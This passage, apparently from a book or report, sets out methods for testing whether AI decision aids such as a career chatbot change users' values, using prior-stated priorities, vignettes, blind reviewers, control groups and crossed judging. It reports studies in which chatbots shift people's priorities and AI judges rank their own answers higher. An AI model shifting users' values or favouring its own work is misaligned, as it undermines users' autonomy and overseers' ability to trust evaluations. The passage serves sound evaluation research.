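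The problem could be worse in multicriteria decision analysis, the kind of exercise that did best in the trials. Patients rate how much each feature matters to them, and a model calculates which option fits. If researchers then score the choice against the same ratings, a good match may show only that patients did what the model recommended. An AI aid could get a perfect score this way. Ruth's chatbot could ask her to rate "freedom from guilt" out of 10, recommend the job based on her answer, and then report that she had chosen in line with her values.

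Somebody else should therefore collect the criteria before the first conversation, in the user's own words where possible. In one medical questionnaire, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, people name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among those areas. Ruth might give 35 to her parents, 25 to work, 15 each to friends and money, and 10 to her health. If she does this again six months later, the evaluator can see which areas have gained or lost points and whether she has named any new ones.

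These numbers also need careful reading. Because they must add up to 100, Ruth can't give work more points without taking some from another area, such as her parents, even if she cares about them as much as ever. She may also leave out an area because she forgot it or because it is going so well that she no longer thinks about it.

Asking people to write down their priorities in advance might change how they respond to the aid. In the kidney experiments by Chan and colleagues, people who had already made ten decisions seemed harder to sway than people who hadn't made any. If writing down priorities has a similar effect, the aid will sway users in the evaluation less than ordinary users, and the developer will underestimate its influence. That effect would also be a good reason to offer the exercise to everyone.

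### Testing a career adviser

Vignettes can serve as criteria stated in advance without requiring people to put numbers on their values. Suppose the developer of Ruth's chatbot writes four short cases about engineers who each accepted a job. The cases differ only in how good the job is and how far it is from the engineer's parents. Ruth rates each decision from 0 to 10 before her first conversation, after the third evening but before she accepts her own job, and again six months later.

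| Fictional engineer | Before | After the third evening | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: better job, near her parents | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben: better job, four hours away | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Carla: ordinary job, near her parents | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Dev: ordinary job, four hours away | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Points lost by living far away | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Points gained from a better job | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows come from comparing engineers who differ in only one respect. At first, living far away lowers the rating by 5 points, whether the job is better (9 − 4) or ordinary (7 − 2). Six months later, it lowers the rating by only 2. If Ruth had only become more generous, all four ratings would have risen by the same amount, leaving these differences unchanged. Since the differences shrank, her priorities seem to have changed.

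Ruth's own choice was between a life like Ben's and a life like Carla's. By her original ratings, choosing Ben's life is a loss of 3 points. By her latest ratings it is a gain of 2. As in Martin's case, the developer can split up what she now reports:

2 = −3 + 5

The middle column helps show when the change happened. The penalty for living far away fell by 2 points before she accepted the job, so her experience of the new city can't explain that part. The remaining 1-point fall could come from new friends, or from the tendency to favour whatever one has chosen. A talk with her brother that week might explain some of the earlier fall, and the developer would need a control group to rule out influences like that.

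Because the ratings varied so much in the study by Topp and colleagues, the developer should also have users rate the cases twice before they open the chatbot, perhaps a week apart. If Ruth's figure for living far away drops from 5 to 3 during that week, a similar drop after three evenings of conversation means very little. The case descriptions should stick to facts, such as "has lunch with her parents every Sunday". If a case says that Carla "feels she should stay close to her parents", Ruth may read that as love the first time and as guilt the next.

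If the developer did all this and found the same shift in hundreds of users, it would know that their standards had moved, but not whether they had improved. Nadia would also rate the same four essays differently after her writing course. Bedeian and colleagues note that changing people's concept of something can be the whole purpose of a programme, as when a company wants its managers to agree on what leadership means.

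George Howard could go further because the judges gave him evidence of his students' skills that was independent of the students' old and new standards. The developer has no such independent evidence of how much Ruth should care about living near her parents, so it would still have to apply a process test to the transcripts.

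## Asking independent reviewers

The developer could also ask independent reviewers whether Ruth chose well. An independent reviewer is someone who judges a choice and had no contact with the aid while the user was making it. Ruth's three evenings with the chatbot haven't changed the reviewer's standard, though they may have changed her own.

Even a reviewer who makes many mistakes can be useful. If she approves 70% of the choices that fit the user's prior standard and 30% of those that don't, she is wrong three times in ten. But when a choice has a 50% chance of fitting that standard, her approval raises the probability to 70%. The user's own approval hardly raises it if the aid is very persuasive.

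### Whose standard to use

Suppose the developer asks Ines, who has never used the aid, to review Martin's decision to take job B. She cares equally about pay and free time. Her verdict depends on whose weights she uses.

| Standard Ines applies (pay, free time) | Job A | Job B | Gain from taking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own (0.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| Martin's prior standard (0.7, 0.3) | 6.5 | 5.2 | −1.3 |
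| Martin's present standard (0.4, 0.6) | 5.0 | 6.4 | +1.4 |

If Ines uses her own standard, she approves of job B because she would have liked it herself. This is paternalistic, and a developer that trained its aid on such verdicts would push every user towards what reviewers like. Researchers who study flattery by AI do use crowd judgments as a baseline, but mostly on whether someone treated another person badly. Outsiders have a better claim to judge that than how much Martin should care about money.

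If she uses his present standard, she gets the same 1.4 as Martin and the original problem returns. She might notice that he had misread an offer letter, but not that the aid had changed his weights.

Martin's prior standard is the most useful for detecting self-ratification, but Ines has to reconstruct it. If the developer recorded his weights beforehand, a spreadsheet could do the sum, but Ines would still be needed to judge what the weights leave out. For example, Ruth might have given her parents 35 points out of 100 without saying whether one visit a month would be enough.

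### How well people apply someone else's values

When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains how researchers test surrogates. They might ask a patient whether she would want a ventilator if a stroke left her in a coma, then separately ask the surrogate to predict her answer.

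*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed those wishes with them.

A reviewer can also score well just by knowing what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. The developer should therefore test reviewers on questions on which its users disagree.

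It is less clear whether talking to the person helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies that suggest it does. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. In the other, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions may mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A reviewer who became more confident without becoming more accurate would be worse than one who admitted she was guessing.

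Reviewers may also ignore the standard they are supposed to use. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict what a patient wanted. Five said they wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. To detect this, the developer could ask each reviewer which job she would take herself and which one fitted Ruth's prior standard. If her two answers match for nearly every user she reviews, she is probably applying her own values.

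Ruth's friends have probably spent six months hearing her explain why she moved. If the chatbot gave her that explanation, it has influenced them too. That would make them less independent than strangers, though they may seem better qualified, and the economist Steven Levitt used friends' reports in a study of major life decisions.

### What reviewers should see

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor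 had the same information in both versions.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said the result shouldn't count.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people preferred the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. The classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the first deck is a bad one, but not after a red card. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose again and 3 became more willing. When the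 classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

Telling reviewers to ignore the result is therefore not enough, and the developer should hide it from them. If they learn that Ruth was promoted, they will probably think better of her decision, even if nobody could have predicted the promotion. Baron and Hershey also point out that we can't infer from a result how much the decision-maker valued each possible outcome, so Ruth's promotion is no evidence of how much she cared about her parents.

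Reviewers need everything relevant that Ruth knew when she decided. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be a fair clue to how good a decision was when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so an incomplete file would give reviewers a good reason to want the result. Ruth's file should contain both job descriptions, the salaries, the rents, her parents' health and her own account of her priorities from before she used the chatbot.

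The file should leave out the chatbot's arguments, because they could change a reviewer's standard just as they may have changed Ruth's. The rent calculation is a fact and belongs in the file even though the chatbot helped with it. The chatbot's suggestion that her worry sounded more like guilt than love is an interpretation and should stay out. The file also shouldn't reveal which job Ruth chose, since reviewers might start looking for reasons to agree with her.

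### Why ten reviewers may count as two

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of their individual mistakes, but it works less well if they tend to make the same ones. Suppose all their errors vary by the same amount, and r is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of the average of n reviewers is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single reviewer. For independent reviewers it would be 1/n. The panel is therefore worth this many independent reviewers:

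effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. A thousand such reviewers would still be equivalent to slightly fewer than two. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6, and so are five with a correlation of 0.1. The developer may gain more by finding reviewers who think differently from one another than by adding reviewers.

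One reason reviewers make the same mistakes is that they all consult AI, and it is hard to stop them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) studied a large machine-learning conference that banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the banned reviewers admitted using one anyway. Paid online reviewers may be no better. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) cites a study in which 34% of workers on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey of 155 researchers on the subject, nine admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

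AI use doesn't always change the verdicts. The conference assigned some papers and reviewers to the two rules at random, and Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores or acceptance rates, even though 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule reported using a model. But that rule barred reviewers from asking the model to assess a paper. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied another conference, where AI had written or heavily edited about a fifth of the reviews. Those reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance than human ones, and their scores were a point higher on average. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so part of the gap may reflect who used it and on which papers. Still, if AI did cause the difference in weights, it changed the standard these reviewers applied.

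Using different chatbots wouldn't necessarily make reviewers independent. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities towards personal interests, yet the advice people wrote did not become detectably more alike. A panel could therefore give varied reasons while every member leaned slightly towards Ruth's career. Adding reviewers wouldn't reduce this shared bias, and the formula doesn't measure it, because correlation reflects only errors that vary from case to case.

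Reviewers who never use AI may still pick up ideas from people who do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on a forecasting website by comparing forecasts on 179 questions from before and after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for everyone getting closer to the truth, he found no sign that people had moved towards the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and more accurate than the models.

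### AI models as reviewers

A developer could use a panel of AI models to review thousands of files cheaply, but the models may make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. He counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

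Better models still tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. The models were about 92% accurate, but their errors were strongly correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families.

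| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 3 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent, but not more accurate than the three leading models alone. The leading models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The effective number measures how much separate information a panel provides, so a developer also needs to know how accurate each reviewer is.

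AI reviewers also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models placed it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was almost three places. Because this measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model wouldn't seem biased just for writing better answers. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the models respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

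This could matter even if the AI reviewer never sees the chatbot's messages. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people's written advice retained words and ideas from their conversations. If Ruth explains her decision in phrases she picked up from the chatbot, a reviewer built on the same model might rate her reasoning as especially sound. The developer should at least use models from other companies and give them only the file from before Ruth's first conversation. Even then, agreement among several AI reviewers should count as little more evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

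### When the user and the reviewers disagree

Suppose Ruth says moving was right, but most reviewers think staying fitted her earlier standard better. Ruth may now approve of moving only because the chatbot changed her standard. The reviewers may also lack something Ruth knew, or have different values.

The developer can test for missing knowledge by letting Ruth reply. She might explain that her parents had already told her they planned to move in with her brother. If the reviewers change their minds after hearing this, the file was incomplete and their first verdict shouldn't count against the chatbot.

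A difference in values should show up when reviewers answer both questions. One reviewer might say that she would have stayed near her own parents, but that Ruth had wanted to leave for years. That reviewer disagrees with Ruth about how to live but agrees that the move fitted what Ruth wanted.

Capture is more likely if the reviewers know all the facts, have shown that they can predict Ruth's earlier judgments, and still think that moving didn't fit those judgments. But she may have learned something, as Nadia did on her writing course. To find out, a different group should read the conversations and apply a process test, because the reviewers need to judge the choice without having seen the chatbot's arguments.

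Agreement can mislead too. If nearly everyone would take a certain job, reviewers will approve of it without understanding the user, just as the stranger guessed that every stroke patient wanted the drug. Ruth and the reviewers may also have learned from the same self-help books to treat family duty as guilt.

### A workable procedure

The developer could put these precautions together as follows:

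1. Before Ruth opens the chatbot, an interviewer from outside the company records her circumstances and priorities. Ruth also rates several fictional cases, like those of the four engineers, and the interviewer keeps some of her ratings back.
2. After Ruth decides, the interviewer adds any facts she learned in the meantime, but not the chatbot's interpretations.
3. At least five people from different backgrounds read the file separately, in a supervised room without access to AI. They don't know which job Ruth took, how it went or whether she used an aid.
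4. Each reviewer predicts the ratings that the interviewer kept back. They then say which job fits Ruth's prior standard, how sure they are, and which job they would choose themselves.
5. Ruth reads their reasons and can correct mistakes or add things she knew when she decided. The reviewers then give a second verdict, and the developer keeps both.

The ratings in step 4 have known answers, so the developer can use them to measure how accurate the reviewers are and how strongly their errors correlate. The developer should compare each reviewer with a simple guess based on the average user's ratings, and give little weight to any reviewer who is no more accurate than that guess.

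Ruth's reply could reintroduce the chatbot's arguments. If she writes that she had only ever felt guilty about her parents, the reviewers will hear the chatbot's theory from the person whose values they are trying to respect. Reviewers who change their minds should therefore say which statement persuaded them. A new fact about her parents' plans is a good reason to revise a verdict, but if she has only described her feelings differently, the reviewers should check the transcript to see whether the chatbot suggested that description.

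This process could take several people a few hours per decision, so the developer would probably review only a sample of users. It should invite them at random, before they use the chatbot, because people who are already proud of a decision may be more willing to let strangers examine it.

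## Comparing users with control groups

Reviewers can judge whether moving fitted what Ruth cared about beforehand, but nobody can show what she, or any other individual, would have done without the chatbot. The developer can estimate what a large group would have done without it by recruiting people who face similar decisions and randomly choosing who uses the chatbot. Those who decide without it are the control group.

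### What random assignment fixes

If the developer compared its users with people who had never opened the chatbot, the groups might differ from the start. People who ask a chatbot about a job offer may already be leaning towards accepting it, or they may have fewer friends to ask. Either could affect how they feel six months later, whatever the chatbot told them. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not tends to even out such differences in a large trial.

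A control group also accounts for influences that users and controls share, such as people's tendency to like what they have chosen. If 90% of users and 88% of controls endorse their choices, most of the users' approval probably has little to do with the chatbot.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute that shows how misleading users' answers can be without a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a popular language model at the time. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the model's advice and measured their well-being with questionnaires.

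Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Even among people who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% had. Compared with people who ignored the advice, those who followed it rated it about 1 point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better, and their well-being improved more. A developer without a control group might well have concluded from these results that the advice was helping users.

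But the model also gave the control group tips about hobbies, and 59.5% of them had followed the tips. Those who had rated the advice about 1 point higher than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved at least as much. Overall, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, and no better or worse by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who follow advice may simply be more ready to make changes in their lives.

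Everyone in the trial talked to an AI model, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off talking to a friend or to nobody. It also measured how people felt, which is different from whether they chose well. For example, someone might take a demanding job they believe in and be no happier for it.

### Each group answers by its own standard

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the chatbot may then change the standard that only one of them uses to rate its jobs. Suppose everyone in a trial has the same two offers as Martin and starts with his weights. The controls take job A and rate it 6.5. The aided users take job B, and the conversation changes their weights as it changed his, so they rate their job 6.4. The developer sees nearly equal ratings and concludes that its chatbot makes little difference, although the chatbot has changed both the jobs people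 took and what they care about.

Crossed judging can reveal this. Aided and unaided people each judge choices from both groups, without knowing which group made them.

| Who is judging | Controls' choice (job A) | Aided users' choice (job B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 6.5 | 5.2 | −1.3 |
| Aided users | 5.0 | 6.4 | +1.4 |

Each group prefers its own choice. The two differences are 2.7 points apart, which is the change of standard from Martin's example. The developer can find this change without having recorded anyone's weights in advance, because the controls never talked to the chatbot. The controls' values will also have changed in the ways people's values usually do over six months, as they have children or get promoted, so the developer won't attribute those changes to the chatbot.

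Now suppose another trial gives these results:

| Who is judging | Controls' choice | Aided users' choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| Aided users | 5.5 | 7.2 | +1.7 |

Both groups prefer what the aided users chose. With the same weights as before, we would get these figures if the chatbot had helped people find a job with nearly the same pay as the controls' job (6.4 against 6.5) but far more free time (7.7 against 4.8). The users' standard has still moved, since they prefer that job by more than the controls do. A developer who only asked each group about its own job would report a gain of 1.2 (7.2 minus 6.0). The controls' judgments support a gain of only 0.8, but that figure doesn't depend on anything the chatbot taught its users to value.

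When each group prefers its own choice, the developer can't tell from crossed judging which group is right and would still need a process test. The controls' answers do help check Howard's condition that Ruth would have regretted the alternative. If most people like her who stayed near their parents are glad they did, she would probably have been glad too.

### Running a crossed comparison

For a fair comparison, the judges should get the same kind of files as the independent reviewers, with the chatbot's interpretations removed. An editor should also rewrite each person's reasons in plain language, because aided judges may otherwise recognise phrases from their own conversations and favour the people who use them. No judge should assess their own choice or a friend's.

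Each group may prefer its own choice partly because it made that choice, like the students in the experiment by Simon and colleagues. To separate this effect from that of the conversation, the developer could ask some people in each group to judge the files just before they make their own decision. Any difference between the groups at that point comes from the conversation, because these people haven't chosen yet.

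Crossed judging can also miss a real benefit. Suppose job A pays more and job B leaves more free time. Half the people in a trial care mostly about pay and half about free time. The chatbot helps each person take the job that suits them, while the controls choose out of habit and half of them end up in the wrong job. Both groups are split equally between the two jobs, so judges who apply their own weights will rate the two groups' choices about equally on average, even though the chatbot has spared half its users a mistake. To detect this kind of help, the judges should also rate how well each choice fits the priorities that the person wrote down beforehand.

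### Two aids that push in opposite directions

The developer could also run an opposite-advice trial, which randomly assigns undecided people like Ruth to a chatbot that encourages them to move or one that encourages them to stay. If 90% of each group endorse their choices six months later, endorsement is as poor a guide to which advice was better as it was to Mary's health plans. A developer that tested only one chatbot would have taken its 90% as good evidence for that chatbot's advice.

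Equal approval doesn't prove that either chatbot manipulated anyone. Both options may be about equally good for people who really can't decide, and people may adapt to whatever they end up with.

If the groups' answers differ, the developer has to allow for people who would have done the same with either chatbot. Suppose 70% of people move after using the first chatbot and 30% after using the second, so the difference in advice swayed 40% of them. Later, 88% of the first group and 80% of the second endorse their choices. If the chatbots affect endorsement only by changing what people choose, the 8-point difference must come entirely from the people who were swayed:

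effect of moving on those swayed = difference in endorsement / difference in choices

20 points = 8 points / 0.4

But a persuasive chatbot can violate that assumption. Someone who would have moved anyway may feel better about moving after the chatbot has told them for three evenings that independence matters most. Part of the 8 points would then come from a change in the person's standard, but the calculation would attribute it to moving. The calculation is safer when people's decisions are influenced by something that can't give them reasons.

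### Deciding by coin toss

For *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt set up a website in 2013 where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin and get an answer without any reasons for it. Their questions included whether to quit their job, leave their partner, go on a diet or get a tattoo. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant carrying on as before. Levitt had 22,511 tosses after excluding those with technical problems. He surveyed people two and six months later. About 30% had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed.

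A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. Two months later, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made a change than those who got tails. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, the difference was 11 points. At two months, the toss had almost no effect on people deciding whether to move, which was part of Ruth's decision.

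Levitt used the same kind of calculation as above to estimate how making a change affected the people whom the coin had swayed. For important decisions, he found:

| Question | When he asked | Estimated effect of making a change |
|---|---|---|
| Did you make the correct decision? (0 to 1) | 2 months | +0.46 |
| Would you decide the same way again? (0 to 1) | 2 months | +0.29 |
| How happy are you? (1 to 10) | 2 months | +0.55, but could easily be chance |
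| How happy are you? (1 to 10) | 6 months | +2.15 |

People who made a change because of the coin toss were more likely to think they had decided correctly than people who stayed put because of it, so they weren't simply approving of whichever option the toss gave them. This suggests that later endorsement can carry some information about the options when nobody has argued for either.

However, at two months people were surer of their decisions but not clearly happier. They may have correctly foreseen benefits that took longer to arrive. They may also have talked themselves into approving of something difficult, such as a break-up. Levitt raises this possibility about their reported happiness, and it applies at least as well to their approval. He asked about the decision only at two months, so he can't show whether their approval lasted.

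Approval and happiness were also only weakly related. Across all decisions, the correlation between thinking the decision correct and being happy was 0.18 at two months, and the correlation with happiness at six months was 0.10. A developer that asks Ruth whether she chose well will therefore learn little about how happy she is, and vice versa.

The friends' reports help address the worry that people who had made a change exaggerated how happy they were. Among people with a friend who also answered, those who had made an important change rated themselves about 1.0 point happier at two months than those who hadn't, and 1.3 points happier at six months. Their friends put the gaps at 1.0 and 1.4. But these figures compare everyone who made a change with everyone who didn't, regardless of how the coin landed, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Too few friends answered to estimate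 the coin's effect from their reports.

Levitt asked the friends how happy the person was, and he says he regrets not also asking whether the person had made the right decision. Their answers would have been a useful comparison, although some of them had presumably heard the person's own account of the decision.

The participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast. Those who obeyed the coin were somewhat more likely to answer the surveys, which Levitt estimates could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months.

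### When most people accept either outcome

The Turnaway Study followed American women who had sought abortions between 2008 and 2010. Some were up to two weeks under their clinic's time limit and had the abortion, while others were up to three weeks over it and the clinic turned them away (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015, *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*). Nobody assigned the women at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their later views. The study also included women who had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy.

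In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020) estimated from a statistical model that 97.5% of the women who had abortions thought a week later that the decision was right for them, and that 99.0% thought so after five years.

A separate paper from the study covers 161 women whom clinics had turned away. Secular Pro-Life, a group that opposes abortion, quotes its figures. A week after the refusal, 65% still wished they could have had the abortion or didn't know. That share had fallen to 12% by the first interview after the birth and to 4% after five years.

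Most women in both groups therefore came to accept what had happened, although their first reactions were very different. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, 90% of the women who had an abortion near the limit felt relief a week later, compared with 49% of those who were refused one. The women clinics turned away hadn't chosen that outcome, so the tendency to like what one has chosen can't explain why they accepted it.

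The researchers' interviews suggest that bonding with the child was part of the reason, much as in Harman's example of the young mother.

The two groups answered different questions, which limits the comparison. The researchers asked women who had abortions whether the decision was right for them, given their situation, but couldn't ask this of women who hadn't had one. A woman who no longer wishes she had gotten an abortion may still think the clinic should have let her decide.

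*The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women’s Satisfaction* reports critics' objections that the study's yes-or-no question can't show how satisfied women were, and that the words "given your situation" may have made them think back to how their situation looked at the time. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and those who declined may have felt differently.

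These figures can't show which outcome was better for the women, let alone what the law should be. The researchers also report that being turned away harmed women's finances and physical health, which their later acceptance would not have revealed.

### Repeated use

Ruth talked to her chatbot for three evenings, but many people consult one every week. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

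They propose measuring several effects separately:

- The immediate effect compares people using the aid for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have used it all along with people using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the aid after using it with people who never had it.

To measure all of them, some people in the trial always have the aid and some never do. Others start using it at different times, and the rest stop at different times.

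The four fictional engineers from the test of Ruth's chatbot show how this could work for a changed standard. Suppose the developer asks people to rate the engineers after six months, and calculates how many points an engineer loses for living far from their parents. People who have never used the chatbot take off 5 points, new users 4.5, long-term users 2, and people who have just stopped using it 3. The immediate effect is half a point and habituation adds 2.5, so a trial of first-time users would miss most of the influence. The 2-point difference between people who have stopped and people who never started is a carry-over, the part of the influence that could affect what former users say in a later survey.

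Carry-over also makes it risky to use people as their own controls. If Martin uses a chatbot for only some decisions, he may make the others by a standard he picked up from it. The difference between the two would then understate the chatbot's influence. Wang and Baiocchi show that switching help on and off between decisions can bias the results when people adapt to the help. They had simpler tools in mind, such as alerts for doctors, but say that the same concepts apply to language models.

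The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues found faded quickly, but it followed a single short conversation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Some used a model that had access to their earlier conversations or survey answers, and others used one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

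All the groups used an AI model, so comparing them shows only what personalisation added. Similarly, a developer that compares two versions of its chatbot will miss any influence they share. Akbulut and colleagues also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek advice from humans. If regular users turned to friends less, they would hear fewer opinions that might counter the chatbot's.

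### Influence that spreads to the control group

Most trials, like Wang and Baiocchi's framework, rely on the assumption that one person's use of an aid doesn't affect anyone else. But Ruth might tell a colleague that her worry about her parents turned out to be guilt. If the colleague is in the control group and starts to see her own family that way, the chatbot has influenced both groups. The difference between them shrinks, so the developer underestimates the effect. Crossed judging has the same weakness, because the chatbot has also influenced the standard by which the controls judge.

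The developer can reduce this spillover by assigning whole workplaces or families to use the chatbot or go without it. But people in the same workplace tend to give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information. The formula for panels of reviewers applies here too. If ten colleagues' answers correlate at 0.1, they give about as much information as 5.3 independent people. A trial with 1,000 people in 100 such workplaces would then be about as informative as one with 526 unconnected people.

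### Running out of unexposed people

As more people rely on AI, fewer will agree to do without it. METR (2026), an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran into this problem when it measured whether AI makes programmers faster. Experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

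METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these new estimates unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept some people away too. METR thinks the experiment probably underestimated the benefits of AI because it left out the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

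A trial of Ruth's chatbot could lose people in a similar way. Those who refuse to make a big decision without a chatbot may be the ones it has influenced most, in which case the trial would underestimate its influence. Others may join the control group but quietly use a chatbot, as some of the conference reviewers did despite a ban.

Controls who follow the rules may still have used other chatbots for years. Suppose those conversations lowered the controls' weight on pay from 0.7 to 0.5. At that weight, job A is worth 5.5 and job B 6.0, so the controls choose job B too. Both groups then agree on job B in crossed judging, and the new chatbot seems to have influenced nobody's choice. But the controls would have chosen job A with the weights they held before they used any chatbot.

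METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that more people agree to the conditions and follow them. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join.

A developer could avoid asking anyone to give up AI by varying a single feature. For example, it might give half of its users a chatbot that comments on their motives and the other half one that doesn't. Crossed judging could then show whether the comments change people's standards, but not the effects of anything both versions do. To measure those effects, the developer needs people who have used chatbots very little, and it would be wise to record how they judge a set of fixed cases while it can still recruit enough such people.

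## Waiting before asking

If a developer can't find enough people who have never used a chatbot, it can still wait before sending the questionnaire. Ruth's developer waited six months. By then the chatbot's arguments may have lost some of their influence on her, she knew what the new job was like, and her friends and colleagues may have given her other ways to think about her decision. Her answer should be more informative than one from the third evening.

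But six months is long enough for Ruth to get used to the city and forget how much she enjoyed Sunday lunch with her parents. She might fall in love, or her father might get sick. If she kept the app, she may have had fifty more conversations with the chatbot. Some other users will have stopped answering the developer's emails. A longer delay makes these problems worse, so whether waiting longer helps depends largely on how quickly the chatbot's influence fades.

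### How long AI's influence lasts

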